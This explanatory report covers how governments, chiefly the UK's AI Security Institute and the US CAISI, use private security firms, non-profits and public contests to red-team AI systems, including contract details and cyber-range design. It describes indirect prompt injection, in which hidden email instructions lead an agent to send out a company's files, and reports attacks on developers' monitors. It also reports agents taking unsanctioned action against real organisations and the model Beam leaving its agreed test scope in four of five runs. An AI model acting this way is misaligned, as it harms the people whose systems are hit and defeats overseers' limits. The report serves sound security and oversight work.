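# Private security firms in government red-teaming of AI systems

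## What AI red-teaming is and who does it

In red-teaming, authorised people, or programs they direct, test a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Armies did it first, and computer-security departments later adopted it. Governments now want it for AI systems because criminals and hostile states can attack these systems or use them to attack others. Governments often lack the staff to do this alone, so private security companies do part of the work. Sometimes a government pays them, and sometimes the developer, the company that builds the AI model being tested, does.

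The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, defines a *red team* in its security glossary as a group of people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" against an organisation's security. It defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* more loosely, as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. The second definition doesn't mention an adversary, and much of what people now call AI red-teaming doesn't imitate any particular attacker.

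A penetration test is narrower than a red-teaming exercise. It is a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into a defined computer system and report the weaknesses found. Several of the definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry add that assessors work under specific constraints. The main constraint is the scope, which sets out the systems a tester may attack and the actions they may take. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes red teams, which model an adversary and map weaknesses from that adversary's perspective, from penetration testers, who actively attack a computer system to find its vulnerabilities.

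*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as red. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, using independent evaluators to play the attacker against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations were already hiring outside "tiger teams" to attack their defences. Hiring outsiders for this work is newer in AI. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in the field knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security.

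### The public exercise of 2023

In August 2023, DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosted a public contest in breaking chatbots. The organisers counted 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations with models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 challenges, such as making a model get a sum wrong or claim that a made-up ocean is real. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence organised the event, Scale AI built the platform, and the White House helped design the challenges.

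The White House also had to persuade the developers to take part, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, a report from the conference floor. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, said that the agreements with them were "more constraining than I'd like." The judges could not always tell whether a model had failed. When one participant got a model to rank doctors above other professions, the experts disagreed about whether it had done anything wrong. The following year's exercise gave participants a more definite task, which was to find flaws that the model's own documentation had missed, as a prizewinner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

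According to CyberScoop, no industry existed in 2023 that could carry out AI red-teaming at scale. One does now, though its members do not all use the term in the same way. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that red-teaming often concerns a model's security, but increasingly also means provoking the model into undesired or incorrect answers. The interviews in *Organization Matters* (2025) show both uses. Staff at outsourcing firms, which AI developers hire to test their products, described simulated attacks that look for technical risks. Others emphasized catching harmful content before the public sees it, and one interviewee compared the job to content moderation.

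### One agent, three tests

"Red-teaming" is used so loosely that it is useful to ask what any given test could have found. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a model that can use software tools as well as write text, manage its office email. The agent reads incoming messages, answers the routine ones, books meetings and fetches files from the shared drive. Testers can examine it in three quite different ways.

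A capability evaluation tests what harmful tasks a model can do, often with its safeguards reduced. The testers use the model by itself, so the company's mailbox hardly matters. They might ask it to write a convincing fraudulent message to each of a hundred employees, or to break through a cyber range, a simulated network on which people can practise attacks without touching real systems. In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, explains how to look for the upper limit of a model's ability. It recommends testing the model when it is most powerful, typically after training is complete and before anyone adds guardrails, giving it every available tool, and considering a specific kind of attacker instead of one with unlimited resources. Testers remove the guardrails because a model's refusal to do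 a task does not show that it is unable to do it.

In a safeguard test, the protections are back in place and the tester tries to defeat them. Posing as a dishonest user, he asks the agent for the hundred fraudulent messages. If the agent refuses, he tries other wordings and pretexts, or uses a program that searches for them, until the agent complies or he runs out of time. The result matters a great deal if the capability evaluation has shown that the model writes very good fraud, but little if its fraud is useless.

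In a system security test, the user is honest and the attacker is someone else. The target is the whole product around the model, including its tools, accounts and network. The obvious way for an outsider to attack an email agent is to send it an email with hidden instructions. When the agent reads the email, it may follow those instructions instead of its owner's. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives the developer's trusted instructions and the untrusted contents of the mailbox as a single input, with no firm separation between them.

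CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of such an attack. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. One of these resembles the imaginary company above. It has an email client, a calendar and cloud storage, with 40 ordinary user tasks and 14 malicious ones, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page. In each trial, the agent encountered data containing an attack while doing a legitimate task. The hijack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task. CAISI added more harmful goals to the standard set, including sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger and running a program from an untrusted address.

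The strongest attack already in the set succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI's staff then worked with British government red-teamers to develop attacks for this particular model, which succeeded 81 per cent of the time on held-back user tasks. Making 25 attempts at each of five selected malicious tasks also raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. The model was an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages are out of date. The gap between the existing and tailored attacks still matters, because a good score against known attacks may reflect only a lack of effort by the attackers.

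CAISI's office was a simulation, however. A full system security test would also cover which accounts the real agent can reach, whether any control stops it from mailing files out of the company, and whether anyone would notice. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red-teaming for mostly neglecting these questions and concentrating on the model. This matters because a pass on one kind of test is poor evidence about another. An agent that refuses every improper request from its users may still forward the company's files to a stranger, because forwarding files is ordinary office work and need not look like misuse.

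### The testers

Two government bodies appear in almost any account of this work. The first is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its 2026 work covers both capabilities and safeguards. On its blog, UK AISI has reported on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an automated technique for getting past the best-defended models, and its attacks on the monitors that developers use to oversee their own systems. It has also reported that agents in one of its routine cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

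The Commerce Department renamed its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its role looked much the same as before, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* observed. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By the end of that month CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's page of that name, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, such as those relevant to cyber attacks and to biological and chemical weapons. Its careers page,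 updated on 30 September 2026, describes six teams, none of which is hiring.

Neither body has a right to access unreleased models. Leading developers bring theirs to CAISI voluntarily, and AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary too. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so CAISI could assess two Chinese ones in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, without depending on developers' cooperation.

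Developers also have their own red teams, which know the model best and can reach parts of it that outsiders seldom see. But Michael Sellitto, an Anthropic policy official, told CyberScoop at DEF CON that "one thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale." CyberScoop noted in the same article that developers do not necessarily have an incentive to expose their products' flaws.

Non-profit evaluators are somewhat separate from both. The best known is METR, which measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete by themselves. NIST says CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, another non-profit. The line between non-profit and commercial work is not always clear. CyberScoop calls Humane Intelligence a non-profit, but in the organisers' announcement of the DEF CON contest, it offers staff to AI companies that want their products reviewed.

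Testing firms are companies that red-team AI systems for profit. Some specialise in AI security, such as Irregular, which found in a joint study with AISI that evaluators must allow a model a great deal of computation before they can judge its hacking ability. Others are general security consultancies that began with penetration testing and now also test AI systems. Crowd platforms employ few attackers themselves and instead invite large numbers of outsiders to attack a system, rewarding those who succeed.

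Gray Swan, a specialist firm, also works with a crowd. Its contest with UK AISI in March and April 2025 drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and paid out $171,800 in prizes, according to Gray Swan (2025). About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or one in 29. Every system failed at least once, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. The contest was meant to test whether agents keep to their deployment policies, "especially under attack" (Zou, Lin and colleagues, *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*). A later Gray Swan contest dealt only with hijacking. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and attacks again succeeded against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The paper on that contest, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt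 Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has authors from Gray Swan, the government bodies CAISI and UK AISI, and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### Two routes to a government

A government can contract a firm to red-team an AI system, choosing the questions and receiving the report itself. Developers also hire firms to attack their models, usually before release, and the government sees those results if the developer shares or publishes them.

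American policy currently relies on AI companies to pay for independent external assessments, which they agreed to commission under the White House accord of September 2026. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes these commitments as voluntary. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) states that the audit reports go to committees of the companies' own boards, so the developer controls the step between a security firm's findings and any official.

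Some arrangements don't fit either description neatly. CAISI calls its part in the hijacking contest a research collaboration. It contributed to the method of analysis and is due to receive competition data, including the participants' attack strategies.

Much of the public evidence about testing firms concerns work that developers paid for. Developers often summarise outside testers' findings in the safety reports they publish with new models. A government that buys a test of a national-security risk has good reason to keep the results secret. The published record may therefore be a poor guide to what firms do for government clients, who are not preparing to launch a product and may want to know different things.

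## Why governments hire security firms, and on what terms

Britain is a good place to see what a government buys from outside testers because it publishes notices of its contracts. The buyer is usually the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI. A government may hire a security firm because it is short of staff, computing power or time. It may also want people who attack systems for a living, or a second opinion on what a developer has told it. Several of these reasons apply to hiring any capable outsider, not just a security firm.

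### The reasons, and how well they hold up

Pay is the most obvious difficulty. Apart from senior leaders, UK AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Even that maximum depends on a "technical allowance" of £68,525 on top of £76,475 in base pay, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open advert for its cyber team. An older advert, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security researcher*, offers a smaller base and a larger allowance, but the same £145,000 total.

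Contracts let governments use security specialists who would not work for a government salary. In early 2024 DSIT bought twelve weeks' work from Pattern Labs, a US security firm that now trades as Irregular, for £293,151 (DSIT, 2024). That sum would cover a year's salary for two people at the top of the institute's pay scale. The comparison is rough, because the firm may have put several people on the job and an employer has costs besides salaries, but outsourcing is unlikely to save money here.

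Some people do accept government pay. UK AISI has about 100 employees, and The New York Times reported that its in-house red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. The pay argument is probably stronger in the United States. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, while the British government has put £360 million into its institute, although the two figures may cover different periods. The argument also does not favour security firms over non-profits, which can pay more than the civil service too. The largest of the British testing contracts described below went to a non-profit.

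Computing power is a weaker reason to hire security firms. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, CNN's Hadas Gold quoted Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that CAISI lacks the manpower, technical staff and access to computing power that the big technology companies have. But Ji was commenting on CAISI's agreements with developers, which she thought could help fill the gap. A government short of computing power has a reason to work with companies that own data centres, and security consultancies generally don't own them. UK AISI tells recruits that they will have "ample compute," and none of the DSIT contracts below is for computing time. Most are for test material, which the institute can run itself.

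Governments also hire outsiders to get a lot of work done quickly. DSIT (2025) said that UK AISI needed outside evaluations "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite." The department gave Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for them from October 2024 to March 2025. A supplier can provide a team for just six months, whereas the institute asks for a commitment of at least 24 months in its advert for cyber researchers.

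Contracting a security firm can take months. Bidding for a later Pattern Labs contract closed on 6 June 2024, and work began on 17 September, nearly fifteen weeks later (DSIT, 2024). A contract with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, took almost thirteen weeks to arrange (DSIT, 2025). By contrast, UK AISI released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. Outside firms can therefore help a government build tests in advance, but to test a new model that quickly, the government needs staff already in post or a contract already running.

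A better reason to hire a security firm is that its staff regularly attack real organisations' defences, with permission, and see which ones fail. DSIT wanted some of this experience from Pattern Labs, whose attacks had to be "representative of attacks likely to be seen in the real world," according to PublicTechnology, a British news site that quoted the contract. But the contract excluded the more common and less severe kinds of attack, such as those that interrupt a service or steal users' data. That left attempts to get an AI system to help with weapons, crime or election interference, and few penetration testers in 2024 can have had much practice at those.

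The government can also hire people with this experience directly. UK AISI has advertised for cyber researchers with a background in penetration testing, designing cyber ranges or finding software flaws for rewards. The same advert mentions "coordinating teams of internal and external cyber security experts", so the institute evidently regards the two groups as complementary. An employee who leaves a security firm for Whitehall may lose touch with current practice after a few years, while a firm's staff stay current through work that other clients pay for.

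The last argument for hiring firms is their independence from developers. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister, told The New York Times that AI companies "can't be left to mark their own homework." *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) repeats several criticisms of developers' in-house red teams, including that the testers are not sufficiently blinded, look for harms the developer has already thought of, and are too similar to one another. These are good reasons not to rely on developers alone, but they are not obviously reasons to hire a firm, since a government's own testers are also independent of the developer.

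A firm may even be less independent than they are, because developers are often its customers. PublicTechnology found that Pattern Labs said on its website that it helps AI laboratories "push the frontier of technology." Hiring a firm doesn't solve the problem of access either. UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained and created, and a contractor working for the institute would have to get that information from the same developers.

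Outsiders are useful for checking the government's own work. In October 2025 DSIT paid SaferAI, a French non-profit, £63,542.92 to review how UK AISI assesses risk (DSIT, *Justification*, 2025). DSIT chose SaferAI without a competition, which is not ideal for a review of one's own methods, but the institute's staff could hardly have done the review themselves.

### The first British contracts

The British government began hiring security firms to test AI before UK AISI existed. In September 2023 its predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, needed tests of what AI models could do in cyber attacks. DSIT hired Trail of Bits, a US security firm, for £406,100 without a competitive tender. DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) refers to the firm's "unique capability" but does not explain what it was.

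Three more such awards followed in early 2024. DSIT received one tender for each and gave the same reason, that the services "can only be supplied by" the chosen company "owing to technical reasons." One award paid Crystal Peak Security £183,675 to work on automating cyber operations and reverse engineering, which is working out how a program functions without its source code (DSIT, *Cyber Operations and Reverse Engineering Automation*, 2024). Another, the February 2024 contract with Pattern Labs, covered cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice (DSIT, *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work*, 2024).

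The remaining award, "Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts," has the title closest to the subject of this report. It ran from 9 February to 21 May 2024 and cost £160,750.23. The supplier was an arm of a research institute rather than a security firm. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* names it as Turing Innovations Limited, and company-register copies published by kompany and in Endole's *Turing Innovations Limited* show that The Alan Turing Institute controls the company. The Turing is Britain's national institute for data science and AI, founded in 2015 by five universities and a public research council, according to C2D3's *The Alan Turing Institute*.

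DSIT (2024) first published the wrong supplier and company number for this contract, and corrected them on 8 April. The next day it changed the dates and raised the value from £107,166.82. The description in both notices repeats the title, so the notices don't show which models the experts attacked, how many experts there were, or what help "assisted" refers to.

The increase was exactly half the original price. In the same week, DSIT also raised the Pattern Labs contract by half, from £195,434 to £293,151. The procurement regulations of the time allowed a buyer to add up to half the original price without a new competition if it needed extra services or met unforeseen circumstances. DSIT's notices give no reason for either change, but the department seems to have raised both contracts by as much as it could.

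With these extensions, the four direct awards came to a little over £1 million, a small sum for a government. In such a new field, there may have been only one suitable supplier for each job, but the claim is difficult to check because rivals can't compete for a direct award. When DSIT held a competition for cyber and autonomy evaluations in 2025, it received 18 bids.

### From direct awards to competition

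From mid-2024, DSIT bought most of this work through a dynamic purchasing system. Suppliers apply to join a list, and the department either invites those on it to compete for an order or buys from one directly. This is quicker than an open tender and gives more firms a chance than a direct award does.

Gray Swan, the firm behind the attack contests described earlier, received a £440,000 order from DSIT that ran from June to October 2024. For capability evaluations, DSIT wanted private capture-the-flag exercises, in which an attacker proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Some of these exercises simulated an attack from beginning to end. DSIT also wanted scenarios for measuring how easily attackers could bypass the safeguards of AI agents (DSIT, 2024). DSIT spelled the supplier's name "Grey Swan Security Inc", but the file name of the published contract uses "Gray Swan".

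Pattern Labs began two more contracts on the same day in September 2024. In one, worth £459,000, DSIT (2024) commissioned a plan for testing frontier models for the abilities that would most increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The firm had to justify its claim that the plan was comprehensive, design the tests, advise on how to use them, and comment on other evaluations DSIT produced, which is closer to consultancy than to attacking systems.

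The other contract, for £459,875, was for attacks on safeguards. It shows better than any other public document how a government and a testing firm divide the work. DSIT listed three kinds of product that the firm might deliver:

- reports and discussions on new attacks against frontier AI systems, and on ways to stop them;
- code for the attacks and the matching protections, with experiments to evaluate both;
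- collections of harmful requests that a model ought to refuse.

PublicTechnology reported that the firm spent the first month agreeing precise requirements with UK AISI's safeguards researchers, then wrote a plan for discovering attacks and delivering results continuously. For the remaining five months, its research team would meet one of the institute's researchers every week to report progress and get feedback. DSIT could extend the arrangement by three months. The firm was to attack systems including the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2.

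Weekly meetings are important because they let the buyer redirect the work. Attack research is unpredictable, and a requirement that seemed sensible in June may be useless by December if developers have changed their models. To take part in these meetings, the buyer also needs to employ someone who understands the supplier's work.

DSIT then bought two cyber ranges for testing models, one resembling critical national infrastructure and the other a company's network. Hack The Box won the first contract, worth £590,500. The second, worth £999,600 and lasting only seven weeks, went to a Seattle supplier that DSIT (2025) lists as "SpecOpsInc".

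The two specifications are almost identical. Each supplier had to design a realistic network and the tasks an AI agent would need to complete to attack it from end to end. The supplier also had to make the range compatible with Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, and provide a program that graded the agent's attempts automatically. Every task had to come with a working solution, since a model's failure at an impossible task would reveal nothing. Human baselines and an estimate of the expertise each task required would let the institute compare a model with a person. Nobody was to try the tasks on any model whose use was logged. DSIT doesn't give the reason, but a developer's logs can end up in training data, and a model trained on the answers could complete the tasks without the skills they were meant to test.

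### Who won the largest testing contract

In July 2025 DSIT signed a contract with a partner to research and evaluate the cyber and autonomous capabilities of AI models. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) puts the contract's total value at £5 million, twice the initial estimate of £2.5 million. Thirteen of the 18 bids came from small or medium-sized enterprises. Quality counted for 70 per cent of the score, price for 20 and social value for 10, whereas price was the only criterion listed for the direct awards of 2023 and 2024.

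Rethink Priorities UK, part of a non-profit research organisation better known for its work on animal welfare and global priorities than for cybersecurity, won the £5 million contract. DSIT had already hired it under a £545,000 contract to design and build capture-the-flag tests for the institute, covering the separate skills an AI model would need for a cyber attack (DSIT, 2025). DSIT's notice of the £5 million contract names no subcontractors, so a security firm may still be doing some of the work.

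Some of the other suppliers were not security firms either. According to a notice that DSIT (2024) replaced on the day it appeared, Faculty, a London AI company, had a £298,630 contract to improve the institute's threat models, which describe who might attack an AI system and how. DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024) is for IT health checks, the British government's term for penetration tests of its own computer systems, and not for attacking AI models.

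The private security firms Pattern Labs, Trail of Bits, Gray Swan and Hack The Box all did substantial work for the British government. But a research institute's company won the contract with "red teaming" in its title, and a non-profit won the biggest order for tests. DSIT seems to have cared more about particular skills than about what sort of organisation had them.

### What a supplier signs

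Most of the notices give only the price, the dates and a short description. For the Hack The Box contract, DSIT also published the order form, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), which contains some of the terms.

The firm could invoice DSIT after finishing setup and after completing each scenario, but could not bill by the hour. DSIT would pay only for scenarios it accepted as successful. The firm also had to sign a security aspects letter, which sets out what information is sensitive and how to protect it. None of the firm's own standard terms applied. The contract incorporated standard schedules on key staff, continuity after a disaster, and "exit management", the handover at the end of a contract.

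Paying for results suits a cyber range, which either works or does not, but would suit red-teaming less well. A tester paid only for successful attacks will prefer easy targets, and one who fails to break a good safeguard after a month of honest effort has still produced useful information. This may be why DSIT asked Pattern Labs for a "steady stream of relevant output" instead of a fixed number of successful attacks.

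The parties signed the order form in December 2024 with parts of it unfinished. Government contracts often provide for service credits, which are deductions from the price when a supplier performs badly. The parties left these credits for later, and the signed form still has the template's instruction to insert a value for the maximum. Missing two agreed deliverables in one month would count as a "critical" failure, but the form alone doesn't show how much the supplier would lose. DSIT also withheld three of the five special terms from publication, so the published form is incomplete, though unusually detailed.

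### Does buying build capacity or replace it?

A government that buys all its testing may after a few years be unable to do any without the supplier. The terms of the British contracts suggest that DSIT wanted to avoid this. UK AISI receives the solutions and the graders along with the ranges, and can run them on its own software after the supplier has left. The attack code and the collections of harmful requests from Pattern Labs can also be used to test later models, at least until developers learn to block those attacks.

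The AI Security Institute also seems to have learned from what it bought. In 2024 and 2025 DSIT paid outside suppliers to build cyber ranges. By 2026 the advert for the institute's cyber team listed building them among its own staff's daily work. The New York Times described one exercise the institute was using to compare models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. DSIT's notices don't show whether this was the enterprise range it had bought the year before. In another advert, for a manager to run the team's research programmes, the institute said it expected the team to deliver "more complex research programmes and evaluations" over the following twelve months.

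The government has also funded other public bodies. Find a Tender (2026), the official procurement site, lists a £10.5 million contract with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, for a Centre for AI Measurement. The centre's tasks include research on how to evaluate highly capable AI systems. The contract is worth about twice as much as the Rethink Priorities one, although a measurement centre can't replace a team of attackers. The AI Security Institute also mentions more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers, and makes Inspect free for anyone to use and extend.

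There is also evidence that governments come to depend on particular firms. Pattern Labs' three contracts were worth about £1.2 million together, and the first, which it won without competition, can only have helped it win the others. In June 2026 DSIT gave Avella Security a short-term contract for security and programme support at UK AISI because the work needed "immediate continuity of delivery to maintain programme outputs" (DSIT, 2026). Avella's work may not have included red-teaming, but a buyer that cannot accept an interruption is in a poor position to bargain with its existing supplier.

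On balance, the British purchases seem to have built up the institute's own capacity more than they replaced it, because the institute already had researchers who could specify the work, meet the supplier every week and reuse the results. A government without such researchers could sign the same contract and be left with code that none of its staff knew how to run. Once the best models can complete a cyber range, the institute also needs a harder one, which it must either build or buy.

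### American agreements with developers

The best-documented arrangements in the United States are agreements with AI developers rather than purchases. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under which it evaluates their models before and after release and does joint research with them. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

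Such an agreement is between the government and the developer whose model is being tested. The developer provides access voluntarily, and CAISI's announcement mentions no payment by either side. If the developer stops cooperating, CAISI has less leverage than it would under a paid contract, which obliges a supplier to deliver something and lets the buyer refuse to pay if the supplier doesn't. CAISI's priorities can also change. It renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

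CAISI gets some of the extra staff it needs from other government agencies. Their evaluators may take part in its tests, and they regularly give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government that CAISI convenes. Using these experts is a sensible alternative to hiring a security firm when the question depends on secret information, such as what a hostile state's hackers can already do without AI. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton made a similar point in a statement that Gold quoted, crediting CAISI with "technical, scientific and national security expertise" beyond the company's own tests. But borrowed experts have other jobs, and their agencies may want them back just when a dangerous new model appears.

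Security firms can work with the American government without selling it anything. NIST runs an AI consortium whose members sign cooperative research and development agreements. Under US law, a federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and other resources to such an agreement, but it may not pay the outside partner. Members gain contacts and some influence over NIST's methods. Membership does not mean that the government has hired a firm or approved its work.

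Gray Swan worked with the British and American governments on different terms. DSIT paid it £440,000 for specified tests, which gave the British government more control over what the firm tested than CAISI had. CAISI was the firm's research partner in a later, large hijacking contest, which promised CAISI the attack data without its having to organise the contest by itself.

### Recruiting testers from the public

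Instead of hiring a firm, a government can invite the public to attack a system. Kennedy and colleagues describe three such exercises from late 2024, all run by Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that helped to organise the 2023 DEF CON contest. Some of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence, and one works for the Singaporean agency that took part, so they have a stake in how the method is judged.

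The first exercise was part of the pilot of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models online in September and October 2024, in three settings. They tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, errors or nonsense from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. The low stakes were probably sensible in such an open trial, but they also mean that the exercise is little guide to how the public would do against a more dangerous target.

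The organisers then used it as a qualifying round, choosing testers from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. Two teams attacked office software from four companies that had applied to take part. The teams also judged whether NIST's list of generative-AI risks was a useful guide for red-teaming. The organisers partnered in this exercise with a part of the US government that the paper does not name.

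This is a cheap way to find talented people who don't work for security firms. It also answers one criticism of in-house red teams, since several hundred strangers are unlikely to share a developer's assumptions about what might go wrong.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority worked with Humane Intelligence, using the method to look for bias in language models across nine countries and languages, both in person and online. An ordinary security firm would have had little to offer here, because a penetration tester from London or Washington cannot easily tell whether an answer in Thai would insult someone in Bangkok. The exercise gave the Singaporean government data it could use to build new tests, and the paper reports that the government was actively pursuing this.

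Open testing is too risky for some models, however. Kennedy and colleagues' exercises used finished models with their safeguards on. Nobody would give several hundred unvetted volunteers an unreleased model with its safeguards removed and ask them to test how well it plans a cyber attack. A government needs a small number of people for that work, whom it can identify, bind to secrecy and hold to an agreed scope. It must either employ them or sign a contract with an organization that does.

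## What skills security firms bring, and what they lack

Machine-learning researchers can train a model, prompt it and score its answers, but most have never broken into a company's network or explained to its owner how they did it. Security firms do both for a living, but they are weaker on the model itself, biology and statistics.

The best-documented case of security skills improving an AI test comes from July 2025, when CAISI's staff looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They found two previously unknown security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Under certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The flaws at first seemed useless because OpenAI's other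 protections blocked their use. CAISI then combined these conventional flaws with agent hijacking, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

A government team did this work, so it is evidence that the skills are valuable but not that governments should outsource them. CAISI (2025) describes its scientists as experts in machine learning and cybersecurity, and a government that can recruit such people needs contractors less. The details come almost entirely from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that the collaboration worked. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* differs from OpenAI's account on one point, reporting that OpenAI's engineers dismissed the flaws at first, whereas OpenAI attributes that mistake to CAISI.

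### Choosing an attacker and setting limits

Security teams start a test with a threat model of the likely attackers, based on records of real intrusions. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AI red teams for often skipping this step, concentrating on the model and ignoring easier ways of doing the same harm. It gives the example of research on jailbreaks, which are techniques for making a model break its safety rules. Some of this research overlooks that an attacker could find the forbidden text with a web search.

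A threat model is largely a way for a machine-learning team to decide what not to test. Researchers could spend weeks trying to make an office email agent write insults. But a thief who wanted the company's files would more likely send the agent a message with a hidden instruction, or guess somebody's password. A consultant who had investigated such thefts would test those methods first.

Governments have this knowledge too. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic credits them with "deep expertise" in intelligence analysis and threat modelling.

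The testers and the system's owner then agree rules of engagement, which set the scope, the permitted methods, the testers' legal protection and the arrangements for reporting. Sinha and colleagues make the owner responsible for defining the aims and granting reasonable legal protection, and the red team responsible for staying within the agreed bounds and reporting what it finds. A team attacking its own model on its own computers can usually manage without such rules, but it needs them when the target is an agent that uses other people's websites. For example, the testers must know whose accounts they may use to prove that a flaw lets an attacker impersonate a user on another site.

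Written rules may not restrain an AI agent that is doing the testing. Gray Swan, the firm that runs the attack contests, gave hacking exercises to Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection. Beam stayed within scope in all five runs of an exercise it could solve that way. When it could finish only by going outside the scope, it did so in four of five runs, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but anyone who tests with agents evidently needs technical barriers as well as a written scope.

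### Building a realistic target

Many tests of a model's hacking ability take place on a cyber range, and building a good one takes specialist skill. UK AISI began with capture-the-flag exercises because a computer can grade them. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute was moving beyond them. Most run only on Linux and place a handful of machines on a network where each can see all the others. They contain few false trails and seldom include the monitoring software that real companies use to catch intruders.

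A realistic range needs several operating systems, firewalls between different parts of the network, and defenders' tools that record whether the agent would have set off an alarm. The contents of its machines also need to fit together. For example, a document on one machine might describe the layout of another part of the network, which an attentive attacker could use later. Software that assembles ranges from standard parts tends to leave out such connections.

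People with these skills are scarce because, in Ghanem's view, they are "busy defending the actual systems that look like this," which strengthens the case for contracting a firm. The security firm SpecterOps (2026) published a message from UK AISI thanking it for designing and building ranges that were "foundational" to the institute's research on multi-step attacks. The firm's legal name is Specter Ops, Inc., so it is probably the "SpecOpsInc" that won the larger of DSIT's two range contracts.

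The firms have since turned this work into products. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and hosting for many copies of a range at once. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Hack The Box launched a range that tests AI agents alongside human operators. These are sellers' descriptions, and a government would still want to check that a ready-made range suits the risk it has in mind.

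Ghanem was sceptical about many of the commercial ranges on the market in early 2025. Some suited an older kind of AI, which learned by trial and error inside a simulation. Others were designed for training courses, which narrow the student's choices to teach one technique. Real intrusions involve a lot of dull searching that may lead nowhere, and evaluators want to measure, among other things, how well an agent persists with it. A security firm can supply the network, but it may need a machine-learning team to explain how agents get stuck.

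### Finding flaws and combining them

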